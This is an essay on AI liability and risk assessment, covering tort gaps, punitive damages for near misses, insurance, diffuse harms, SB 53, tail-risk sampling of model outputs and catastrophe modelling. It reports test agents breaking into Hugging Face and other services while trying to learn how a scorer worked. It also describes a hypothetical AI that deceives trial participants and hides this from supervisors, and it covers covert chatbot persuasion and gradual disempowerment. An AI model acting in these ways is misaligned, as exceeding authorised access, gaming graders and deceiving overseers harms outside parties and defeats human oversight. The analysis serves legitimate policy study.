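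Courts also deny compensation for some losses even when the cause is clear. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover this income, because the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. Many AI failures would cause purely financial losses of this kind. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds election interference and political disinformation to the harms that tort law can't handle. He also told the AXRP podcast that even when someone dies, damages leave out what life was worth to that person.

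Contracts can move a loss away from the company best placed to prevent it. Delta Air Lines said the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, alleging gross negligence, to which such caps may not apply. If the cap holds, CrowdStrike will bear about a hundredth of Delta's loss.

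Victims abroad may be in a weaker position when they sue. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, killed thousands of people. A US judge sent the lawsuits to India, whose government had sought $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce one another's tort judgments, but concedes it may not be feasible.

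People who are not yet born can't sue, and courts may reject their claims later. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected a claim brought for a girl whose mother had been exposed to the drug DES in the womb. The drug had damaged the mother's reproductive system, and as a result the girl was born prematurely, with lasting disabilities.

Other victims lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, even if millions of them lose it together.

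These gaps matter most for companies that could afford to pay for the harm they cause. If courts award only a fifth of the harm in damages, a company with $10 billion counts $1 billion of a $5 billion disaster as its own loss, instead of the full $5 billion. A company with $50 million counts $50 million either way, because even a fifth of the harm would bankrupt it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

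In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had not instructed them to attack another company. Hugging Face neither ran the test nor stood to profit from it, so its losses were external harm.

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation group and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which began on July 11. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The investigators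 had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not estimate the attack's cost.

The attack harmed Hugging Face first. The company detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The harm established so far is the access itself and the work of responding to it, and no reliable dollar total exists. Hugging Face's chief executive called for measures including $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face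 CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, but that figure doesn't measure the damage.

OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. The company said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and Alabama opened an investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

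OpenAI was unusually easy to hold to account because it is large, is based in the same country as Hugging Face, and identified itself. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If nobody had traced the agents, Hugging Face would have borne its costs alone and OpenAI would have recorded no loss.

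### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share listing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, October 2026). The filing also discloses that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a harm is, because companies list remote dangers partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. The settlement is stronger evidence because it is an actual liability that exceeded the available cover.

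Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit. Unlike CrowdStrike's contract, these move losses towards the provider. That should give the provider more reason to prevent them, but it also concentrates many companies' losses in one company. If a provider had fully indemnified all 1,000 companies in the earlier example, it would owe $1 billion after a single shared fault. Even under an uncapped indemnity, a provider can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover.

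### Damages after a near miss

Nobody could sue a company that had caused human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt before it had paid most of the damages. Weil therefore proposes charging companies for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts would award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, for the catastrophe that could have happened.

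*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for one plaintiff's share:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm, from the defendant's conduct, that would be too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

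In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered 1% of the harm, so if the injuries are equally related to the larger risk, each receives $2 billion × 0.01 × 1, or $20 million, in addition to the $100,000.

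The last term directs more money to the most revealing injuries. Suppose the deception caused 50 of the injuries, each with an *EP* of 1, and an ordinary dosing error caused the other 50, each with an *EP* of 0.2. The average *EP* is 0.6, so damages would be about $33 million for each injury in the first group and about $7 million for each in the second.

In the example, the company's expected damages cover the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, damages of $2 billion would add only $200 million to the company's expected costs, and it would take $20 billion to add the full $2 billion. The formula gives $20 billion if *CT* is the compensable harm expected in advance, which is $1 million. Weil defines *CT* that way but suggests estimating it from the harm that actually occurred, here $10 million, which would make the damages ten times too low.

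Near-miss damages can also exceed what a company owns. The company with $50 million creates about $5 million a year in expected harm that it could never pay for. If it has a near miss once every ten years on average, the damages have to be about $50 million to match that harm, which is everything the company has. If near misses come once a century, the damages have to be $500 million, and the company is judgment-proof again. This is partly why the proposal needs Weil's companion idea, compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

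### Can courts set the amount?

*N* is the kind of number that is hardest to estimate, as discussed in the earlier sections. If one expert testifies that the chance of catastrophe was 0.02% and another says 2%, total damages in the drug-trial case could range from $200 million to $20 billion.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, when it knows more than a regulator did beforehand. He also argues that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average.

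The second reply fails when the right award is close to the company's total assets. Suppose the right award against the $50 million company is $50 million, and juries award $10 million half the time and $90 million the other half. The average award is correct, but the company has only $50 million, so it pays either $10 million or $50 million, an average of $30 million.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, worries that the signal to companies would be so indirect and noisy that they might prefer to invest in lawyers. US law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change the malice requirement, but the constitutional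 limit would be harder to change.

Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes happen without smaller accidents first. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that such warnings occur, though not that there would be one for every dangerous system.

### Would liability deter useful systems?

Heavy liability has nearly driven useful products off the market before. By the 1980s, uncertainty about tort claims had left American makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes even to find it, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

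Weil answers that liability, properly applied, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. This is true if the company collects all the benefits. Suppose a medical model is worth $10 million a year to patients and its developer together, the developer keeps $1 million, and the expected harm to outsiders is $2 million. Society gains $8 million from the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the benefit separately. This works only if the government can identify the benefit and pays for it.

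In 1986 the US Congress reached a compromise on vaccine injuries by creating a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault, financed by a small tax on each dose. The price of a vaccine still includes some of the cost of injuries, but manufacturers avoid most of the unpredictable lawsuits. It helped that vaccine injuries were common enough to estimate, which is not yet true of catastrophic harm from AI.

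### Reputation, regulation and compulsory insurance

**Reputational damage** can cost a company money without a lawsuit. Fortune expected OpenAI's handling of the break-in to affect its share price when it goes public. But customers and investors can react only to harm they hear about, and harm to strangers may not change what they buy. The owners also can't lose more than the company is worth, so the risk to its reputation does little to make them account for the largest disasters.

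**Regulation** works even if the company has no money, provided the company must comply before it deploys. A rule could require the $40,000 safeguard. Shavell notes two limits. Regulators have to know which precautions to demand, and a company that obeys still doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Weil thinks the first limit is severe for advanced AI, because developers have most of the expertise and even they don't know how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Liability gives developers a reason to look for safeguards that no rule yet requires.

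**Compulsory insurance** comes closest to putting the missing harm on the company's books, because the premium is due whether or not an accident happens. Its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see what the company does:

| Arrangement | Company's expected cost per year | Saving if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Full cover, with a premium that follows the risk | $5 million | $2.5 million |
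| Full cover, with a fixed premium | $5 million | Nothing |

Either kind of full cover would lead the company to withdraw a system that earns only $1 million a year. But with a fixed premium, a company that kept its system running would have no financial reason to buy even a $20,000 safeguard that it would have bought without insurance. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe how much care companies take, it may be better to require companies to hold minimum assets. However, that rule excludes small companies that could easily pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst case.

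Another option is to make more companies' assets available to cover each risk. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which would give each a reason to share safety tools with its rivals. Shared liability would work less well if a common fault bankrupted several companies at once.

Compulsory insurance is also limited by how much insurers will cover. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use. For larger disasters, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. Companies would then pay for the danger before any near miss, but the fee would depend on the same uncertain probabilities as Weil's damages.

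## Small harms spread over many people or many years

Harm is diffuse if it is small for each person, or slow to build up, but large in total. A widely used AI system could cause such harm in three ways:

- **A small, certain loss to many people.** Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers people towards slightly worse deals, which costs each of them 50 cents a year. If it has a billion users, they lose $500 million a year.
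- **A tiny chance of serious harm in each use.** Suppose one conversation in ten million ends in a serious injury, perhaps because a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. At a billion conversations a day, that is 100 injuries a day, or 36,500 a year.
- **A slow change that no single event reveals.** People might gradually get worse at writing, or trust one another a little less. A decline of 1% a year is hard to notice, but after 20 years it adds up to 18%.

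The first two totals come from simple multiplication and are much more predictable than heavy-tailed losses. If the injuries are independent, the yearly number will usually fall within about 400 of 36,500. But organisations often don't know the figures to multiply, such as the 50 cents or the one-in-ten-million chance, and their procedures may exclude the harm before anyone calculates the total.

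### Many people at low risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose showed in the 1980s that a large group of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a baby with Down syndrome, but where most women have children young, younger mothers have most of the babies with the condition. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in 29 years of dementia data. Most cases occurred in people considered at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed dementia.

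The same could be true of the 100 daily injuries from chatbots. Suppose 1 million of the billion conversations are high-risk, perhaps because the user describes a medical emergency, and one in 50,000 of these ends in injury, for a total of 20 injuries a day. The other 999 million conversations are 250 times safer, with one injury in 12.5 million, but they account for the other 80 injuries. Making every high-risk conversation perfectly safe would still leave four-fifths of the injuries.

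Rose argued that slightly lowering everyone's risk can prevent more disease than treating only the people most in danger. But a measure that greatly helps a population may do almost nothing for any one member of it, which Rose called the prevention paradox, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts. This makes such measures hard to win support for. Protecting high-risk people is more attractive because they seem the most likely to benefit, according to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*.

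Whether Rose's finding holds depends on the disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that if most cases occur in a small high-risk group, concentrating on that group can work better. Rose also warned that a measure for everyone exposes everyone to its side effects, although each person has only a small chance of benefiting. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes others for forgetting this warning.

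A safety warning in every chatbot conversation would have this problem. If it took one second to read, users would spend about 278,000 hours a day reading it. If it prevented half of the 100 injuries, preventing each one would take about 5,600 hours of users' time, or nearly three years of full-time work. That might be worth it to prevent a death, but not a sprained ankle.

### How the harm drops out of a risk register

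Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of the risks they track, and diffuse harm can fail to reach it at several points.

**Materiality thresholds.** Accountants call an amount material if it could affect an investor's decision, and a common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $20 billion before tax, the threshold is $1 billion. The $500 million loss would fall below it even if the company had to repay all of it.

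Dividing the harm among companies makes it look even smaller. If 1,000 companies each had a million of the billion users, each would cause a loss of $500,000. On the scale MIT FutureTech used in its survey of experts, each company's loss is minor, but the total of $500 million is severe.

Incident databases rely on reports, and a person who reports an incident usually needs an event to describe. If people gradually become worse at writing, there is no single event to report. Even serious injuries may go unreported if they look like ordinary bad luck.

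The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused harm of this kind. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are so common that doctors couldn't tell which patients would have had one anyway. Merck withdrew the drug after a randomised trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo. In 2005 David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

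Tests can be too small to reveal rare harms. A company that tests its chatbot in 100,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations. It would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

Detecting small average effects also requires large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, researchers need about 3,100 people in total. They need four times as many to detect a difference half as large.

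The harm from an AI system depends on what people would have done without it, and there is no agreed baseline for that. If a chatbot's billion daily conversations caused 100 injuries but replaced web searches that would have caused 200, the chatbot would prevent a net 100 injuries a day. This comparison is especially hard for slow changes, because once almost everyone uses AI, there is no similar group of non-users left to compare them with.

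To create a comparison group, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, although 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

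An incident report would be very unlikely to reveal this. But the participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. A two-week break also can't show what life would be like if nobody used AI assistants, because the participants' friends and employers presumably kept using them.

Small losses are rarely worth a lawsuit, and class actions are meant to solve this problem by combining many small claims. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that the realistic alternative to a class action was no lawsuits, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." In 2011 the US Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract that barred class actions, in a case about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. In 2021 it ruled that people can't claim damages in federal court for a risk of harm that never materialised. That rules out claims by nearly everyone who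 used a chatbot with a one-in-ten-million chance of harming each user.

A government can sue on the public's behalf instead. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay California cities and counties $305 million over lead paint, after a 19-year public-nuisance case. California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 also alleges a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). But California sued after an identifiable event, the break-in at Hugging Face, so the case is weak evidence that states will sue over harm that has no such event behind it.

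### The "single incident" test in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law's text, reproduced by the policy database AGORA in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

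A chatbot that injured 36,500 people a year in separate conversations would therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the law. Harm from bad medical advice would also be excluded because the law's definition covers only three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader in that it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although its casualty threshold was higher, at 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If an AI agent acting without oversight stole $50 from each of 30 million people, the thefts, totaling $1.5 billion, would probably have counted as a scheme under the draft. Under the final law, a court might treat them as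 one incident or as 30 million separate incidents.

SB 53 is deliberately narrow, and other laws cover fraud and unsafe products. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But because of how the law is worded, this evidence will contain little about diffuse harm. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, which are mostly single events involving death, injury or loss of control. The state must also review some of the law's definitions every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

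### Estimating how often a model gives a rare harmful answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. For each request, they collected one answer built from the model's most likely next word at every step, then 10,000 answers with words chosen partly at random.

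| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect answers from this version and then correct for its bias:

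estimated probability of harm = average of *h* × (*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *h* is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p* is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer, the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

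Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get matching results on these requests and on tests for flattery and invented facts. They also found that rewording a question can change the estimated risk so much that a test using only one wording can be badly wrong. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 reworded versions. Estimates from a sample of the reworded questions predicted the worst risks among the rest fairly well.

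These results still don't provide the number of injuries per ten million conversations. Most people never make the requests in the test, so a company would also need to know how often its users make them. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers can't confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and 1 in ten million is a thousand times rarer. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. Another AI model classified which answers were harmful, and not every harmful answer injures someone.

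*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers still rarer events, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It divides a rare event into steps that are each more likely. For example, seven steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in ten million. Some of its tests used a single-layer model, which is far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

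*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes using a model's internal structure to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster required 20 independent features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, far too low to measure by sampling. At publication, the proposed methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

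### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that slightly changed the political views of everyone who used it could do diffuse harm without making any factual error. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

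Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because these experiments assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

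If the groups were equal in size and the researchers compared only final opinions, the standard error for the covert effect would be about 0.04, larger than the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the error, but the true effect could still be zero or two to three times the estimate.

One percentage point can matter in a close vote. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of about six million. One percent of those voters would be 60,000 people, but the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would cancel out in an evenly divided population. A manipulator would push in one direction and mainly change the minds of opponents. If half the voters were opponents and one percent of them switched, the manipulator would gain about 30,000 votes, or 3,000 if only a tenth of voters used the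 chatbot.

People probably change their vote less readily than their opinion on an economic policy, but even 3,000 votes would have been enough to change the result in Florida. Most elections have much larger margins, so the effect would not change their results. Many other harms matter without crossing a threshold. If a chatbot persuaded 1% of a billion users to skip a useful vaccine, 10 million people would go without it, and each would be at greater risk whatever the others did.

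How long the effect lasts also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of an openly persuasive conversation remained a month later. If covert persuasion faded as quickly, a year of it would have much less than six times the effect of eight weeks. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI out-persuades experts in studies but that there is no evidence of it working in the real world. A 1-point effect would be very hard to see in election results, so the lack of evidence counts more against large effects than small ones.

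A provider could still influence a very large number of people at once, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did. But the best available experiment suggests the effect on each person's politics would be small, and a risk estimate should reflect that.

### Accumulating risk and gradual disempowerment

Some researchers worry most about slow changes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable AI system suddenly overpowers humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society over the years until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

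An invented example shows why a risk register could miss this. Suppose a severe shock occurs once every 20 years on average, and society has a 1% chance of never recovering from each one. The annual risk of permanent collapse is then 0.05%. If ten AI-related trends each add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of not recovering, that chance rises to 5% and the annual risk to 0.25%. Each trend adds only 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk, and the added risk causes no recorded loss until a shock comes.

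Critics can reply that Kasirzadeh describes a possible path but doesn't measure how likely it is. Societies also repair damage by passing laws, replacing bad products and learning to distrust false images, and AI may strengthen some of these defences. The theory is hard to test as a whole, since twenty calm years could mean either that society is coping or that the damage is still building up. But researchers could test parts of it by measuring whether trust is falling or whether hospitals are taking longer to recover from cyberattacks.

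*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't require any shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, competition will push organisations to rely on it, and people will lose much of their bargaining power. Losses in one area can worsen those in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Each decision to replace people may be legal and profitable for whoever makes it, so no organisation would record it as a loss.

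A common objection is that people would keep control if their AI systems reliably did what they wanted, because they could ask these systems to warn them and defend their interests. Pensioners do little paid work but still have votes and property, so people who lose their jobs don't necessarily lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues essentially reply that obedient AI doesn't remove the pressure to compete. A company might do better by automating regardless of what its rivals do, even if all its managers would prefer everyone to automate more slowly. And pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work.

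Neither side has much direct evidence, because no society has yet run mostly on AI labour. The argument identifies a way for a series of sensible decisions to have a very bad result, but it doesn't include a probability that an analyst could multiply by a loss.

### Benefits that nobody counts

A company's register would also omit small benefits spread over many users, for the same reason that it omits their small losses. If each of the billion users of the shopping assistant saved one hour a year and valued it at $5, they would gain $5 billion, ten times what they lost on bad deals. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used surveys to estimate in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it. Leaving out both the gains and the losses could therefore make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

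A product's benefits and harms are hard to weigh against each other because different measures of its value can disagree. In a 2020 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook users typically wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks, which suggests a large benefit. But those who gave it up became slightly happier. People may misjudge what a product does for them, or may value things other than happiness.

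Companies also have more reason to look for benefits than for harms, because they can advertise benefits and charge for them. The total benefit is often irrelevant to a particular decision. If the company could spend $10 million to stop the shopping assistant from recommending bad deals, without making it less useful, the change would save users $500 million a year. It would be worth making whether the assistant's other benefits totaled $5 billion or nothing.

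### Do very small harms add up?

One reason to doubt these totals is that multiplying a small effect by a billion people also multiplies its error. If a study estimates a loss of 50 cents per person, give or take 60 cents, the total is $500 million, give or take $600 million, and could easily be a gain. Researchers who test for 100 effects that don't exist, at the usual 5% significance level, will also find about five that look real. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the main result for loneliness had a p-value of 0.03, which is suggestive but needs replication. But setting every such effect to zero would be a mistake, because it would also remove the real small harms.

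Another doubt is whether it is wrong to cause a harm too small to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, 1,000 torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current to each of 1,000 victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause every victim severe pain. Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do great harm.

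A critic may respond that a torturer who makes no noticeable difference to anyone harms nobody, and that only the group does wrong. Shelly Kagan replies that at least some button presses must make a difference, since all of them together do. A torturer who doesn't know which presses matter should expect to cause 1/1,000 of the severe pain in each of 1,000 people, which adds up to fully torturing one person. Julia Nefsky objects that the boundary between mild and severe pain may be too vague for any single press to matter.

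This dispute matters less to a provider with a billion users than to a small company that adds slightly to a harm caused mostly by others. This is because a single decision by the provider affects all its users, as if one person pressed all 1,000 buttons in Parfit's example.

T. M. Scanlon raised a different objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should save him however many people are watching, because a huge number of small disappointments can't outweigh one person's agony. Alastair Norcross defends the opposite view by pointing out that people accept some extra road deaths for the convenience of driving faster.

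Even if Scanlon is right, the objection doesn't apply to the chatbot that injures 100 people a day, because each of them suffers serious harm. It is a stronger objection to adding up a billion moments of mild annoyance. Adding up lost money is easier to justify than adding up annoyance, because a government that recovered the $500 million could use it to treat people who would otherwise die.

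## How catastrophe models show what an average leaves out

Home insurers have long dealt with losses that are rare, strike thousands of customers at once and barely appear in past claims. Their main tool is the catastrophe model, a computer program that replaces the record of past losses with a long list of possible events. An analyst can use that list to calculate both the average loss and the chance of losing any larger amount.

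### What Hurricane Andrew revealed

Before 1992, insurers in Florida mostly estimated hurricane losses by averaging a few decades of claims. Those decades were quiet, with no major hurricane striking the Miami area after 1965. The older claims also came from a much smaller stock of houses, because Florida's population had roughly doubled since 1970. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew caused about $15 billion in insured losses and bankrupted around ten insurers.

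Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, a small modelling firm called AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many people in the industry thought this was far too high. Instead of relying on what earlier storms had cost, the firm's founder, Karen Clark, had built a model that simulated storms and applied them to the buildings then standing in Florida. Insurers widely adopted such models after Andrew.

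### From events to losses

*From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) describes three modules in a full catastrophe model. One generates events, one converts their intensity into damage, and one converts the damage into financial losses. With the list of insured property, that makes four steps:

1. The modeller creates a set of possible events, each with a yearly rate. For hurricanes, this means many thousands of simulated storms with their own tracks and wind speeds. It is the most expensive part to build.
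2. The insurer lists what the events could hit, with each building's location, construction and value.
3. For each building, the model converts the wind speed at that address into damage. The same wind might destroy 5% of a concrete house's value and 40% of a mobile home's.
4. The model applies the terms of each policy to work out who pays.

The table applies these steps to the 1,000 companies that share an AI model. All the numbers are invented.

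| Event | Events per year | Companies hit | Damage to each | Total loss | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage | 0.5 | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million | $3 million |
| Faulty update | 0.1 | 500 | $100,000 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Attack through a shared tool | 0.02 | 200 | $1 million | $200 million | $4 million |
| Agents corrupt customer records | 0.005 | 800 | $1 million | $800 million | $4 million |
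| Attackers exploit a flaw everywhere | 0.001 | 1,000 | $4 million | $4 billion | $4 million |

The last column adds up to $20 million. Catastrophe modellers call this total the average annual loss, which is the expected loss for one year. A manager who ranked the events by that column would deal with faulty updates first and treat the last three events as equally important.

Companies lose money together because a single event hits many of them. The third column gives the number of companies each event hits, so the table doesn't need a correlation coefficient.

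Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 companies, and each policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $2 million limit. The insurer pays nothing after an outage, because every loss is below the deductible. After the worst event it pays $2 billion and the companies bear the other $2 billion. On average, the insurer pays $12.1 million a year and the companies pay $7.9 million. A modeller could add a column for customers and bystanders, but an insurer's own model normally includes their losses only where a policy would cover them.

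### Drawing the exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows, for each size of loss, the annual probability of exceeding it. To draw one, an analyst sorts the events from largest to smallest and adds up their rates. Events that cost at least $800 million happen 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006 times a year. If events occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−rate)

which is about 0.6% here. With only five events, the curve is a series of steps:

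| Largest event of the year costs at least | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| $6 million | 46.5% |
| $50 million | 11.8% |
| $200 million | 2.6% |
| $800 million | 0.6% |
| $4 billion | 0.1% |

The 1-in-200-year loss is where the curve crosses 0.5%, at $800 million, which is 40 times the average annual loss. There is a 94% chance that ten years of records would include neither of the two largest events.

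This curve covers only the largest event in each year. Modellers usually draw a second curve for each year's total losses, because a year can have more than one event. The area under the second curve equals the average annual loss, and curves with very different shapes can have the same area.

### Three risks and three rankings

The 1-in-200-year loss shows where the worst 0.5% of years begins but not how bad those years are. The tail average fills this gap by averaging the losses over a stated worst share of outcomes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the standard formula, which for the worst 0.5% is

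tail average = (1 ÷ 0.005) × ∫ *L*(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = 0.995 to *u* = 1

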